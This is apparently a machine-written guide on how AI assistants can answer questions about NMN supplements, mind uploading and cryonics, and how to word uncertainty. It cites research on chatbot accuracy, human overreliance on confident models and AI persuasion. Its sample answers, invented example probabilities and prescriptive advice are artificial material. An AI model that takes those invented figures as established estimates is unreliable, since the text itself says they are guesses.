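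The FDA's reversal on NMN is still being challenged in court. Niagen sued the agency in February 2026 over products that it says will compete with its own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bioscience Company Sues FDA Over Dietary Supplement Reversal* (2026). The company argues that unlawful sales should not count towards making a substance a legal supplement. Masterson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Niagen lawsuit challenges FDA’s reversal on NMN, with broader DSHEA implications*, that a federal judge had allowed the case to proceed.

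The FDA excluded NMN because of drug research and readmitted it because of the date of its first sales. Neither decision depended on whether NMN slows ageing, so neither is evidence of harm or benefit. The FDA's *Facts about Dietary Supplements* states that the agency does not approve supplements for safety and effectiveness before companies sell them.

Supporters still tend to treat the two questions as one. When the FDA reversed its position, Rob Verkerk of the Alliance for Natural Health, which had petitioned for the change, welcomed continued access to a nutrient that "supports healthy aging". A user who reads this alongside news of the decision could easily think the FDA had agreed with that claim.

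### Two opposite errors

The more common error is to describe a result in mice, or a change in a biomarker, as a benefit to people. The usual argument for NMN is that NAD+ falls with age and NMN raises NAD+, so NMN slows ageing. The claim that NMN raises NAD+ is well supported, but Yang and colleagues note that evidence of an age-related decline across human tissues is limited. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that NMN slows ageing, because low NAD+ could be a result of ageing rather than a cause.

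Percentages make this error worse. An 8.5% increase on an 80-year life would be nearly seven years, but an assistant should never make that calculation for a user. It is safest to state the species, sex and measurement in the same sentence as the result, as in "female mice lived 8.5% longer in one study".

The opposite error is to say "there is no evidence that it works" when nobody has run a trial that could provide it. Trials of human lifespan have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the death rate at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about 31.4/(ln r)² deaths, where r is the death rate with the supplement divided by the rate without it. Detecting a 10% reduction (r = 0.9) takes about 2,800 deaths. VITAL recorded 978 deaths among nearly 26,000 people, so a similar trial would need to follow roughly 75,000 people for the same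 length of time.

Saying "nobody has tested whether NMN lengthens human life" and "a large trial found no reduction in deaths from vitamin D" is much clearer than saying "no evidence" about both. We can infer little from the lack of evidence on NMN, just as we can infer little from experts' silence about a claim they have never examined. Researchers have studied vitamin D extensively and found little benefit.

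An untested claim still deserves less than even odds of being true. Most substances that experts propose for extending life fail when tested in mice, and the short human trials of NMN could have shown some metabolic benefits but mostly did not.

### How chatbots have answered

Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, asked ChatGPT whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements was effective against six conditions, including cancer, diabetes and joint pain. They collected answers from GPT-4 between July and September 2023 and from GPT-4o in September 2024. Two doctors classed each answer as "effective", "uncertain" or "not effective" and compared it with the published evidence. GPT-4's answers matched the evidence 55.6% of the time and GPT-4o's 58.9%.

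At most 18 of GPT-4o's 74 errors can have been outright endorsements, because it called a supplement effective only 18 times in 180 answers. The other errors, at least 56, came from answers that the doctors had classed as "uncertain" or "not effective". GPT-4o seems to have had more trouble telling those two categories apart, or recognizing the few products that do work, than avoiding false endorsements.

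The wording was also a problem, because 82.5% of the 360 answers used a phrase such as "may help". One said that garlic "may have some potential effects on obesity", then listed ways it might boost metabolism or reduce appetite. "May help" is true of almost anything that nobody has ruled out, so users can't tell from it whether a product has good trials behind it or a single study in cells. The BMJ Group audit described earlier found the opposite problem, confident answers with few caveats.

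Liu and colleagues asked each question once, in Japanese. None of the questions was about ageing, and NMN was not on the list. Both models are far behind current ones, so the accuracy scores probably don't apply to today's assistants. It is still worth checking any model's answers for vague wording.

For *Validation Requirements for AI-based Intervention-Evaluation in Aging and Longevity Research and Practice* (2024), Fuellen, Kulaga and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 whether an overweight man of 50 should take 5 mg of rapamycin a week. To try to improve the answers, they asked again with a list of criteria that included toxicity, causes and long-term data. The second answers had more relevant details and caveats, especially GPT-4 Turbo's.

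This evidence is weaker than it looks because each model graded the other's answers, the researchers checked the grades only for plausibility, and the grading used the same criteria that they had added to the question. In one answer, Claude still concluded that the drug "could potentially provide some longevity and immune benefits", without mentioning that no trial had shown that it extends human life. A list of criteria can prompt a model to mention toxicity, but the model also needs to give the grade of evidence for each benefit.

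### A sample answer

Suppose a user asks, "Should I take NMN?" and says nothing else. The left column is a complete answer.

| Answer | Reason |
|---|---|
| "If you hope it will help you live longer, I wouldn't expect much from it." | It answers the question first, and names the goal because the user may have a different one. |
| "NMN does raise NAD+, a molecule that your cells need, but nobody has shown that this slows ageing in people." | It accepts the part of the claim that is well supported and stops there. |
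| "Across 15 trials of up to 24 weeks, it made no clear difference to weight, blood sugar or cholesterol. Reviews disagree about whether it helps muscles." | It gives the best human evidence, its length and the main disagreement. |
| "No trial has tested whether people who take it live longer." | It says "no trial has tested" because "no evidence" would sound like a failed test. |
| "In one study, female mice lived about 8.5% longer and males did not. A related supplement, NR, did not lengthen life when three laboratories tested it in mice." | It includes the supporters' best result, with the species and sex, and the most relevant result against it. |
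| "Short-term use looks safe for most healthy adults, but nobody knows much about taking it for years. European regulators consider up to 300 mg a day safe for adults who are not pregnant or breastfeeding." | It separates safety from benefit, and gives the dose because some trials used far more. |
| "If you take medicines or have a health condition, ask a pharmacist or doctor first." | Small trials say little about people who are ill or about interactions with drugs. |
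| "If you can easily afford it and are curious, trying it is your call. A long trial in which older people stayed stronger or less frail would make me more positive." | It leaves the value judgement to the user and says what evidence would matter. |

The safety row is worded "looks safe" rather than "is safe" because Yang and colleagues could pool side effects from only 383 people. They found no increase in serious side effects, but their range of plausible values runs from about four fewer to three more per 100 people, so they could have missed a rare harm.

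If a user wants a one-line answer, the assistant could say, "It's probably not worth taking to live longer, because although it raises NAD+, short trials have found no clear health benefit and nobody has run long ones." The assistant can leave out legal status unless the user asks about it or treats it as proof.

If the user asks for odds, the assistant can make a rough estimate from the ITP's record. Suppose that NMN, like a typical candidate, has a 25% chance of lengthening life in mice at several sites, and that such a result would have a 20% chance of carrying over to people. The chance of both is then 5%. The assistant should add that the 20% is a guess, because no substance's effect on lifespan has yet carried over from mice to people.

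## Answering about mind uploading by splitting forecast from philosophy

A long trial could one day show whether NMN lengthens life. "Uploading works" is harder to check because it combines three questions:

1. Can anyone scan a brain and emulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour?
2. Would the emulation be conscious?
3. Would it be the same person?

The first question is about engineering, and future events may settle it. The second depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and the third on what makes someone the same person over time.

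A single probability hides whether a person doubts the engineering, the emulation's consciousness, or its identity with the original person. In an invented example, Ana gives the engineering a 40% chance, consciousness 50% if the engineering succeeds, and identity 40% if the emulation is conscious, which multiply to 8%. Ben's figures are 9%, 95% and 95%, which also multiply to about 8%, though he disagrees with Ana on all three questions. If engineers switched on an accurate human emulation tomorrow, Ben's estimate would rise to about 90%, but Ana's would rise only to 20% because she would still doubt consciousness and identity. An assistant that only says "about 8%" doesn't tell the user which news should change the estimate.

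### How far the engineering has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches what a brain does, while an emulation also reproduces the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. By this definition, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative is a simulation, however convincing it seems.

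To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of its neural activity, and a computer model that fits both. The table shows their progress. The details come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the newer map of the fly, which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at the same time | Computer models |
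|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, from about ten worms | About half | Reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict activity in some circuits, such as those for feeding |
| Zebrafish larva | Images of the whole brain, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch every signal | Reproduce a few behaviours, such as eye movements |
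| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% | Small areas of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | Tiny patches, in patients | Tests of computing power, with simplified neurons |

The new fly map, published in September 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Januszewski and Jain, who develop mapping tools at Google, write that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach". Even mapping the cubic millimetre of mouse brain took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*.

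### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows how many connections run between each pair of neurons, but not the exact strength or delay of those connections, or the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Philip Shiu and his colleagues worked around these gaps in a 2024 model of the fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same settings and calculated the strength of each link by multiplying its number of connections by a single constant, chosen by trial and error. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

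This crude model could still predict which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that another model, of the visual part of the fly's brain, accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different images. Researchers can evidently infer a good deal about function from wiring, at least in flies.

The roundworm is the main evidence on the other side, because researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years and still haven't emulated the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student whose views the McGovern Institute collected, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. He may be right, but few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

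Success with flies may not carry over to people either. Mineault notes that fly brains are much like one another and that their wiring drives much of their function, whereas learning shapes more of the function of the mammalian cortex. In *What are memories made of?*, 46.5% of the neuroscientists thought that reading out a memory might also require measurements of changing brain activity. Researchers have to take those measurements while the animal is alive, because mapping the wiring means slicing up its brain. Recording every neuron in a mammal's brain runs into severe physical limits.

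Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules that link structure to function in small animals, then using those rules to fill in what nobody can record in larger ones. Google's team has released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and structure from one zebrafish larva, the kind of data this plan needs. Nobody knows yet whether rules learned from fish would work for people.

### The "uploaded" fruit fly

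In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating while dots flickered in a digital brain. Millions of people saw the claim, so an assistant should expect questions about it.

*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) explains how the fly worked. When the virtual fly touches food or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body (a real fly has over 1,000) and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom". Other programs, already trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

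The brain model therefore selected among a few behaviours but did not compute the movements for walking. Eon acknowledges that it chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, that the visual activity was "decorative", and that learning and states such as hunger were largely missing. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script ("if dust, groom; if sugar, feed") could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in levels. If so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and the term "upload" is no longer very informative.

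In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's walking proves little about its brain model. They connected a model of the roundworm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to link the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. The reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. The team had not checked whether randomly wired neurons would do equally well, and one reviewer noted that a worm's brain can produce rhythms, which walking also needs. When a user shares a demonstration like Eon's, an assistant can also ask whether the animal would behave any differently if its brain model had random wiring.

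Some of the criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Ken Hayworth, who started the Brain Preservation Prize and advises Eon, said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer the term "digital twin". An assistant can say that nobody has uploaded a fly and still not side with the sceptics on whether anyone ever will.

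The term "digital twin" can also mislead people. Stanford researchers plan to build one of the human brain from data they will collect over five years, as The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports. A model can usefully predict brain activity without reproducing its causes, so users shouldn't infer from the name that anyone is about to copy a person.

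### How much AI could speed this up

Mapping the first roundworm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the expense is proofreading, in which people correct software's mistakes in tracing neurons. E11 Bio (2024), which promotes its own way of avoiding this work, put the cost of proofreading a mouse brain at $7–21 billion and everything else at about $1.1 billion. If AI did all the proofreading at negligible cost, the total would fall by a factor of about 7 to 20. That is already starting to happen, since the latest systems make key errors at most a tenth as often as earlier ones.

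Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up. The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation was 2125, about a century after the survey. If 70% of that century's work were computing and analysis, and AI made it ten times faster, the wait would shrink from 100 years to 37 (30 for the experiments and 7 for the rest). If the share were only 30%, the wait would be 73 years. These shares are invented, and AI might also help to design faster experiments or better instruments, but the date depends heavily on which parts of neuroscience AI speeds up.

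Progress could also be slower than expected. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that two US grants for mapping more of the mouse brain, together worth more than $4 million, were cancelled.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and causes distress and avoidance. If they are right, an emulation that reproduced the relevant organisation of a brain would be conscious, whatever it ran on. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. Her behaviour never changes, and she keeps saying that she feels fine. It would be strange if her experience had been fading all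 along without her being able to notice.

Those who hold a biological view reply that consciousness depends on what living tissue physically does. They argue that a simulated brain may feel nothing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. They would say the woman's reports in the thought experiment stay the same only because the chips were designed to preserve them. Functionalists answer that consciousness may be more like arithmetic than like rain, since a simulated calculator really does add. Some other theories tie consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, so the same emulation might be conscious on one kind of computer and not on another.

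Talking to the emulation would not settle the dispute. An accurate emulation will say it is conscious, because the original person would have said so. Both sides expect that answer, so by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds almost unchanged. Caitlin Lienkaemper of the McGovern Institute adds that no existing theory of consciousness is complete enough to make any measurement trustworthy, and that a theory that worked for human brains might not work for machines.

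Surveys of philosophers' general views do little to show how many think an emulation would be conscious. In a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 32.1% leaned the other way, according to *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021). But many people who hold the biological view are physicalists, while Chalmers rejects physicalism and still thinks that a good enough emulation would be conscious.

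### Would it be you?

On a psychological account of identity, a person survives if someone later has their memories, character and intentions, connected to the earlier ones in the right way. A conscious and accurate emulation could be the person who died. On a bodily account, a person is a living organism, or perhaps a living brain, and stops existing when it dies, so the emulation would be a new person with the dead person's memories.

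*From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025), a student thesis arguing that people can survive uploading, opens with a choice that separates these views. A dying patient can either have their brain transplanted into a new body or have their mind uploaded to a computer that controls one. Someone who thinks they are their brain should choose the transplant, even if it is riskier. On a psychological account, the patient could survive either procedure. Someone who thinks they are the whole organism may expect to survive neither.

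Copying is a problem for the psychological account. If a company runs two emulations of the same woman, both have her memories, but they cannot both be identical to her, because they are not identical to each other. Some philosophers reply that she survives only if there is exactly one copy, but then her survival would awkwardly depend on whether a technician had started a second. On a branching account, one person can continue as two, and each has an equal claim to her past. Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters, and that it should be enough for her if someone continues her mental life.

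People also differ in how much they care about such a successor. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves today. The survey's author found this baffling. An assistant does not need to tell these respondents or the author that they are wrong.

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and 100 questions. One question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (from PhilPapers' *Survey questions*). According to *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), philosophers who thought that people would survive teleportation tended to think that they would survive uploading too. This makes sense, because in both cases a person's pattern continues in new material.

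An assistant that quotes the share who answered "survival" or "death" should include the wording of the question. The word "replaced" in the question means the original brain is gone, so the answers do not cover a scan that leaves the person alive. Respondents could also choose "death" either because they think the emulation would feel nothing or because they think it would be conscious but a different person. As with the survey of doctors, the share who chose an answer is not the probability that it is true.

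### Calibration when no outcome will arrive

An assistant's forecast of a mouse emulation by 2065 will eventually prove right or wrong, but its probability that functionalism is true may never be tested. The assistant can still check that its philosophical probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if it thinks that only a conscious emulation could be the same person, it should not rate survival as more likely than consciousness. But 90% for consciousness and 80% for survival are consistent, as are 10% and 5%, and we may never find out which pair was better.

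The assistant can still describe the debate accurately, and anyone can check whether it has explained functionalism correctly or quoted the survey's exact question. It can also say confidently what follows from each position. On a bodily account of personal identity, for instance, even a perfect emulation would not be the original person. These statements are more informative to a user than "60% likely to be conscious", which many people would read like a forecast of rain.

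Someone deciding whether to pay for brain preservation may still want a number. The assistant can ask how likely she thinks it is that the emulation would be conscious and would be her, and show how her answer changes the overall chance of success. If the engineering has a 40% chance of succeeding, the overall chance is 36% if she is 90% sure and 4% if she is 10% sure.

An assistant that describes the different positions should still point out mistakes in the arguments for them. Someone who says "It would have my memories, so it would obviously be me" is overlooking the problem that two copies could both have those memories. A person who says "It's only a computer, so it can't feel anything" is assuming what they are trying to prove.

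### A sample answer

A user asks, "Will I ever be able to upload my mind?" The left column is a complete answer.

| Answer | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Probably not in the next few decades. Even if it becomes possible, people disagree about whether the upload would be you." | It gives a forecast for the engineering and says at once that this is only part of the question. |
| "Nobody has accurately emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons." | This shows how far there is to go, and needs no hedge. |
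| "Researchers have mapped all the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and models based on such maps predict some of what its neurons do. The 'uploaded fly' in a 2026 video was much less than a copy of a fly." | It includes the best evidence for progress, and corrects a claim that the user may have seen. |
| "In a 2024 survey, the typical neuroscientist gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125. AI could bring that forward by decades if it speeds up experiments as well as data analysis." | It names the source of the date and the condition that could change it most. |
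| "Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate question. Some philosophers think that the right organisation is enough, and others think that consciousness needs living tissue or a particular kind of hardware." | It describes the positions without a number, because no known test could decide between them. |
| "It might be you if what counts is that your memories and character continue. If you are a living body, it would be someone else who remembers your life." | It says what follows from each view and leaves the choice to the user. |
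| "You could ask yourself whether you would still think of the upload as you if the scan left you alive and the two of you could talk." | It helps users to find out what they think, and raises the problem of copies without technical terms. |

If the user insists on a single probability, the assistant can give one for the engineering and make clear that it covers only that: "Going by that survey, there's about an even chance that someone will be able to emulate a human brain by 2125. That doesn't include whether the emulation would be conscious or would be you."

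## Stating uncertainty without dismissing the person

An assistant can make a sensible estimate and still mislead people in how it words it. Suppose it thinks a cryonics customer has about a 1% chance of ever waking up, and that this figure could be far off. It could tell the user this in at least five ways.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Revival is very unlikely." | People attach different numbers to the same word |
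| A range | "Somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 4." | A wide range can sound like a refusal to answer |
| A percentage | "About 1%." | It sounds like the result of a calculation |
| An attributed estimate | "In one survey, the typical US doctor gave about 25%, assuming ideal preservation." | The experts may have answered a different question |
| What would change the answer | "I'd raise my estimate a lot if someone revived a small mammal with its memories." | It doesn't tell the user how likely revival is now |

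### What people hear in a hedge

Words such as "possible" are easy to read but imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. People also tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. An assistant could write "it's possible that doctors will revive you" and mean 1%, while a user might take it to mean 40%.

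Numbers can be ambiguous too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young AI users in the United States about labels such as "85%" confidence. Some read the figure as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer. An assistant can avoid most of this confusion by giving the probability of a specific event, such as "There's about a 1% chance that anyone will revive you", instead of saying "I'm 99% confident in this answer".

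Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, maths or medicine. Some answers were right and some wrong, and most carried a percentage, a "high" or "low" confidence label, or sources. These additions slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

Users who ask about cryonics will not learn whether the assistant's answer was right, so a first impression may last. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives this worry some support. When participants received feedback after each conversation, their reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged. In a second experiment, which recruited 144 psychology students and gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically.

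### How far people rely on confident answers

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked bilingual people 60 hard geography questions. Participants saw only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied less on hedged replies. But people rely on a plain answer, with no marker of confidence, even more than on an emphatic one, so an assistant that leaves out its doubts will sound certain.

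Emphatic wording was a poor guide to accuracy. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to express its confidence, about 15% of its most confident answers across five languages were wrong. The rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than the equivalent hedge in English, so a developer who tests an assistant's wording only in English could miss problems in other languages.

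People are not very good at spotting a wrong answer from the explanation that comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time.

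Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging whether the answers were right, although their own choices were no more accurate. The models tested are old, but the way people read explanations has probably changed less.

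How an assistant words its uncertainty can matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty worked less well. In the paper's own experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, some about each reasoning step, and some about each word.

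Showing uncertainty in more detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw it for each word agreed with the model more often, and those who saw it for each step did less checking elsewhere. No version reliably improved accuracy. If an assistant splits cryonics into five conditions, giving a probability for each could make the total look better researched than it is. One clear sentence about the weakest condition is probably more useful than hedging every line.

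Explaining the uncertainty may not have much effect either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when an AI system reported high certainty. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty had no detectable effect on their confidence.

### OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty

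The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the assistant to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, influence what the user does. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

How sure an assistant should be before it drops the hedge depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, not just on their ranking. Suppose, with invented values, that a confident answer scores 10 points if right and −20 if wrong, and a hedged answer scores 7 if right and −5 if wrong. If p is the chance of being right, the confident answer is better when 10p − 20(1 − p) > 7p − 5(1 − p), or when p is above about 83%. If a confident wrong answer could seriously harm the user and so scores −100, the threshold rises to about 97%.

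This works for questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether NMN raises NAD+. It is harder to apply to "Will anyone revive me?", because a good answer is a probability.

OpenAI wants the assistant to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and not to give its own uncertainty as a percentage unless the user or developer explicitly asks. For uncertain quantities, such as the number of species that died out in the last ice age, the assistant may use round numbers and ranges.

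OpenAI uses a sample dialogue to show how to correct someone gently. A user begins by assuming that the Earth is flat. In the approved reply, the assistant acknowledges that some people believe this, gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user is interested. OpenAI rejects a reply that opens with an apology and a refusal to "agree with or endorse" the claim. When the user says that the horizon looks flat, the assistant agrees that it does, explains that the Earth is too large for the curve to be obvious, and points out that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. In another version, where the user just insists, the assistant repeats that scientists disagree and adds, "I'm not here to persuade you!"

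The reply about the horizon is very good because it takes the user's observation seriously and shows why it does not support the conclusion. The opening reply is weaker because "The consensus among scientists is that the Earth is roughly a sphere" makes a plain fact sound like a majority opinion. "It's round" would be just as polite. Using the same pattern for cryonics would overstate what is known, since "the consensus is that it can't work" would invent a consensus about a question few scientists have studied.

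### When a number carries most of the information

Some evidence supports the default against percentages. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks. Forecasting the repair of a preserved brain is extremely hard. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), AI predictions raised people's accuracy on a set of puzzles from about 25% to between 54% and 61%. Participants rated displays with probabilities highest, but the study found no evidence that the probabilities improved accuracy further.

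Looking up an expert's estimate seems to work much better than reconstructing one. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge, on a four-level scale, how confident scientists had been in 300 statements from United Nations climate reports. The best model matched the scientists 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three people who were not climate experts. Most models overstated the scientists' confidence, especially on weakly supported statements. With web search, the best score rose to 89.3%. The reports print the confidence levels beside the statements, so a model with search could sometimes find the answer. That is a good reason to search for expert estimates where they exist, but nobody publishes such ratings for cryonics.

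*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people notice wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak. For example, a user could easily take the doctors' 25.5% figure as the odds of waking up.

OpenAI's default makes this mistake more likely because it restricts the assistant from giving percentages for its own uncertainty, but not from quoting other people's. An assistant that followed it could give a cryonics customer the doctors' 25.5% and leave out its own estimate of 1%. Saying "very unlikely" instead would not fix this, because it could mean 5% or 0.01%, and someone who would pay $50,000 for a 5% chance might not pay it for a 0.01% chance.

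The default is sensible for most questions. But when a decision depends on how small a probability is, the assistant should offer a rough figure and a range without waiting to be asked. It should call the figure a guess and name the condition that contributes most to the doubt. Developers can make this exception because OpenAI classes the default as a guideline, which they may override.

An assistant should also avoid turning a 1% chance into "one in every 100 customers", which suggests that about one person in each 100 will be revived. If nobody ever learns to repair a preserved brain, none of the 100 will wake up, and if someone does, many of them might. "About a 1% chance for you" avoids that suggestion.

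### What makes an answer dismissive

A label such as "pseudoscience" or "cult" expresses a judgment without giving a reason the user can check. If a professional body has used the label, the assistant can quote it and name the body. "Speculative" is usually fair because it describes the state of the evidence. Calling something a "scam" accuses someone of dishonesty, so it requires evidence that they were dishonest.

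Guesses about people's motives distract from whether their claims are true. Many cryonics customers may well be afraid of dying, but they would be just as afraid if cryonics worked, so their fear isn't evidence against it. The assistant can, however, mention a documented interest, such as Kendziorra's shares in Tomorrow Bio.

Blanket warnings are more polite than dismissal, but they also fail to engage with the user's question. "Always consult a qualified professional" applies to every health question, so it adds no information about the one the user asked, and people who see it under every answer will probably stop reading it. The user can weigh a specific warning, such as "The trials of NMN were too small to rule out rare side effects."

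An assistant can also be dismissive by leaving out the advocates' best argument. If someone asks about mind uploading and the assistant replies only that "a copy isn't you", it has skipped the thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons one at a time. The assistant can check its summary of the advocates' case by considering whether a well-read supporter would accept it. If the argument fails, the assistant can then explain why.

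### Whether respectful argument changes minds

The best-known evidence comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three exchanges, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most participants still believed their theory to some degree.

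Follow-up experiments suggest why this worked. In *Just the facts*, the effect largely disappeared when the same researchers told the model to argue without facts and evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Specific facts therefore seem to matter more than a pleasant manner or the novelty of talking to a machine. Scornful answers usually lack those facts, so there is a practical objection to scorn as well as a moral one.

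The results may not fully apply to fringe claims. Someone who believes that the Moon landing was faked, or that taurine is proven to lengthen human life, has made many checkable mistakes. An assistant has fewer facts to offer about cryonics, because much of the disagreement is about future technology. The aims also differ, since the researchers told the model to reduce belief, while an assistant should make belief more accurate. For someone who thinks preserved brains are mush, that could mean raising their belief in cryonics. Costello's later work showed that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

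Critics of this approach can object that users take courtesy as endorsement. If an assistant writes four friendly paragraphs on vitrification, a user may conclude that it takes cryonics seriously and that she should too. This is plausible, since Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted longer explanations more without getting better at judging them. Praise such as "Great question" or "You've clearly done your research" adds to the problem.

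An assistant should avoid scorn, because it can be blunt about the claim and still be courteous to the person. It can give its verdict in the first sentence, keep the supporters' case short, and say exactly which part it accepts: "You're right that NMN raises NAD+. That doesn't show that it slows ageing." OpenAI's October 2025 update describes a similar approach to distressed users with ungrounded beliefs, acknowledging their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. Some users will still notice only the friendly part, so developers should check what people remember from such answers.

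### Matching caution to the decision

OpenAI asks the assistant to state uncertainty more explicitly when it is less sure and when a mistake would harm the user more. People seem to want this. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 72% about financial planning, compared with 42% for role-play and games.

Spending is the simplest case. A healthy 35-year-old woman who pays monthly for cryonics can cancel next year, but a retired man who plans to hand over the savings his wife will live on may not be able to get them back. The assistant should give him a rough probability that cryonics will work, even if he hasn't asked for one. It should also suggest that he find out what happens to the money if the provider closes, and that he talk to his wife before he signs.

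A supplement's known dangers matter more than its uncertain benefits. Vitamin K, which some people take in the hope of ageing well, can weaken the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. If a user mentions a prescription, the assistant should ask what it is before discussing lifespan studies in mice. It should state known interactions plainly and hedge only where the evidence is uncertain, as it is on ageing.

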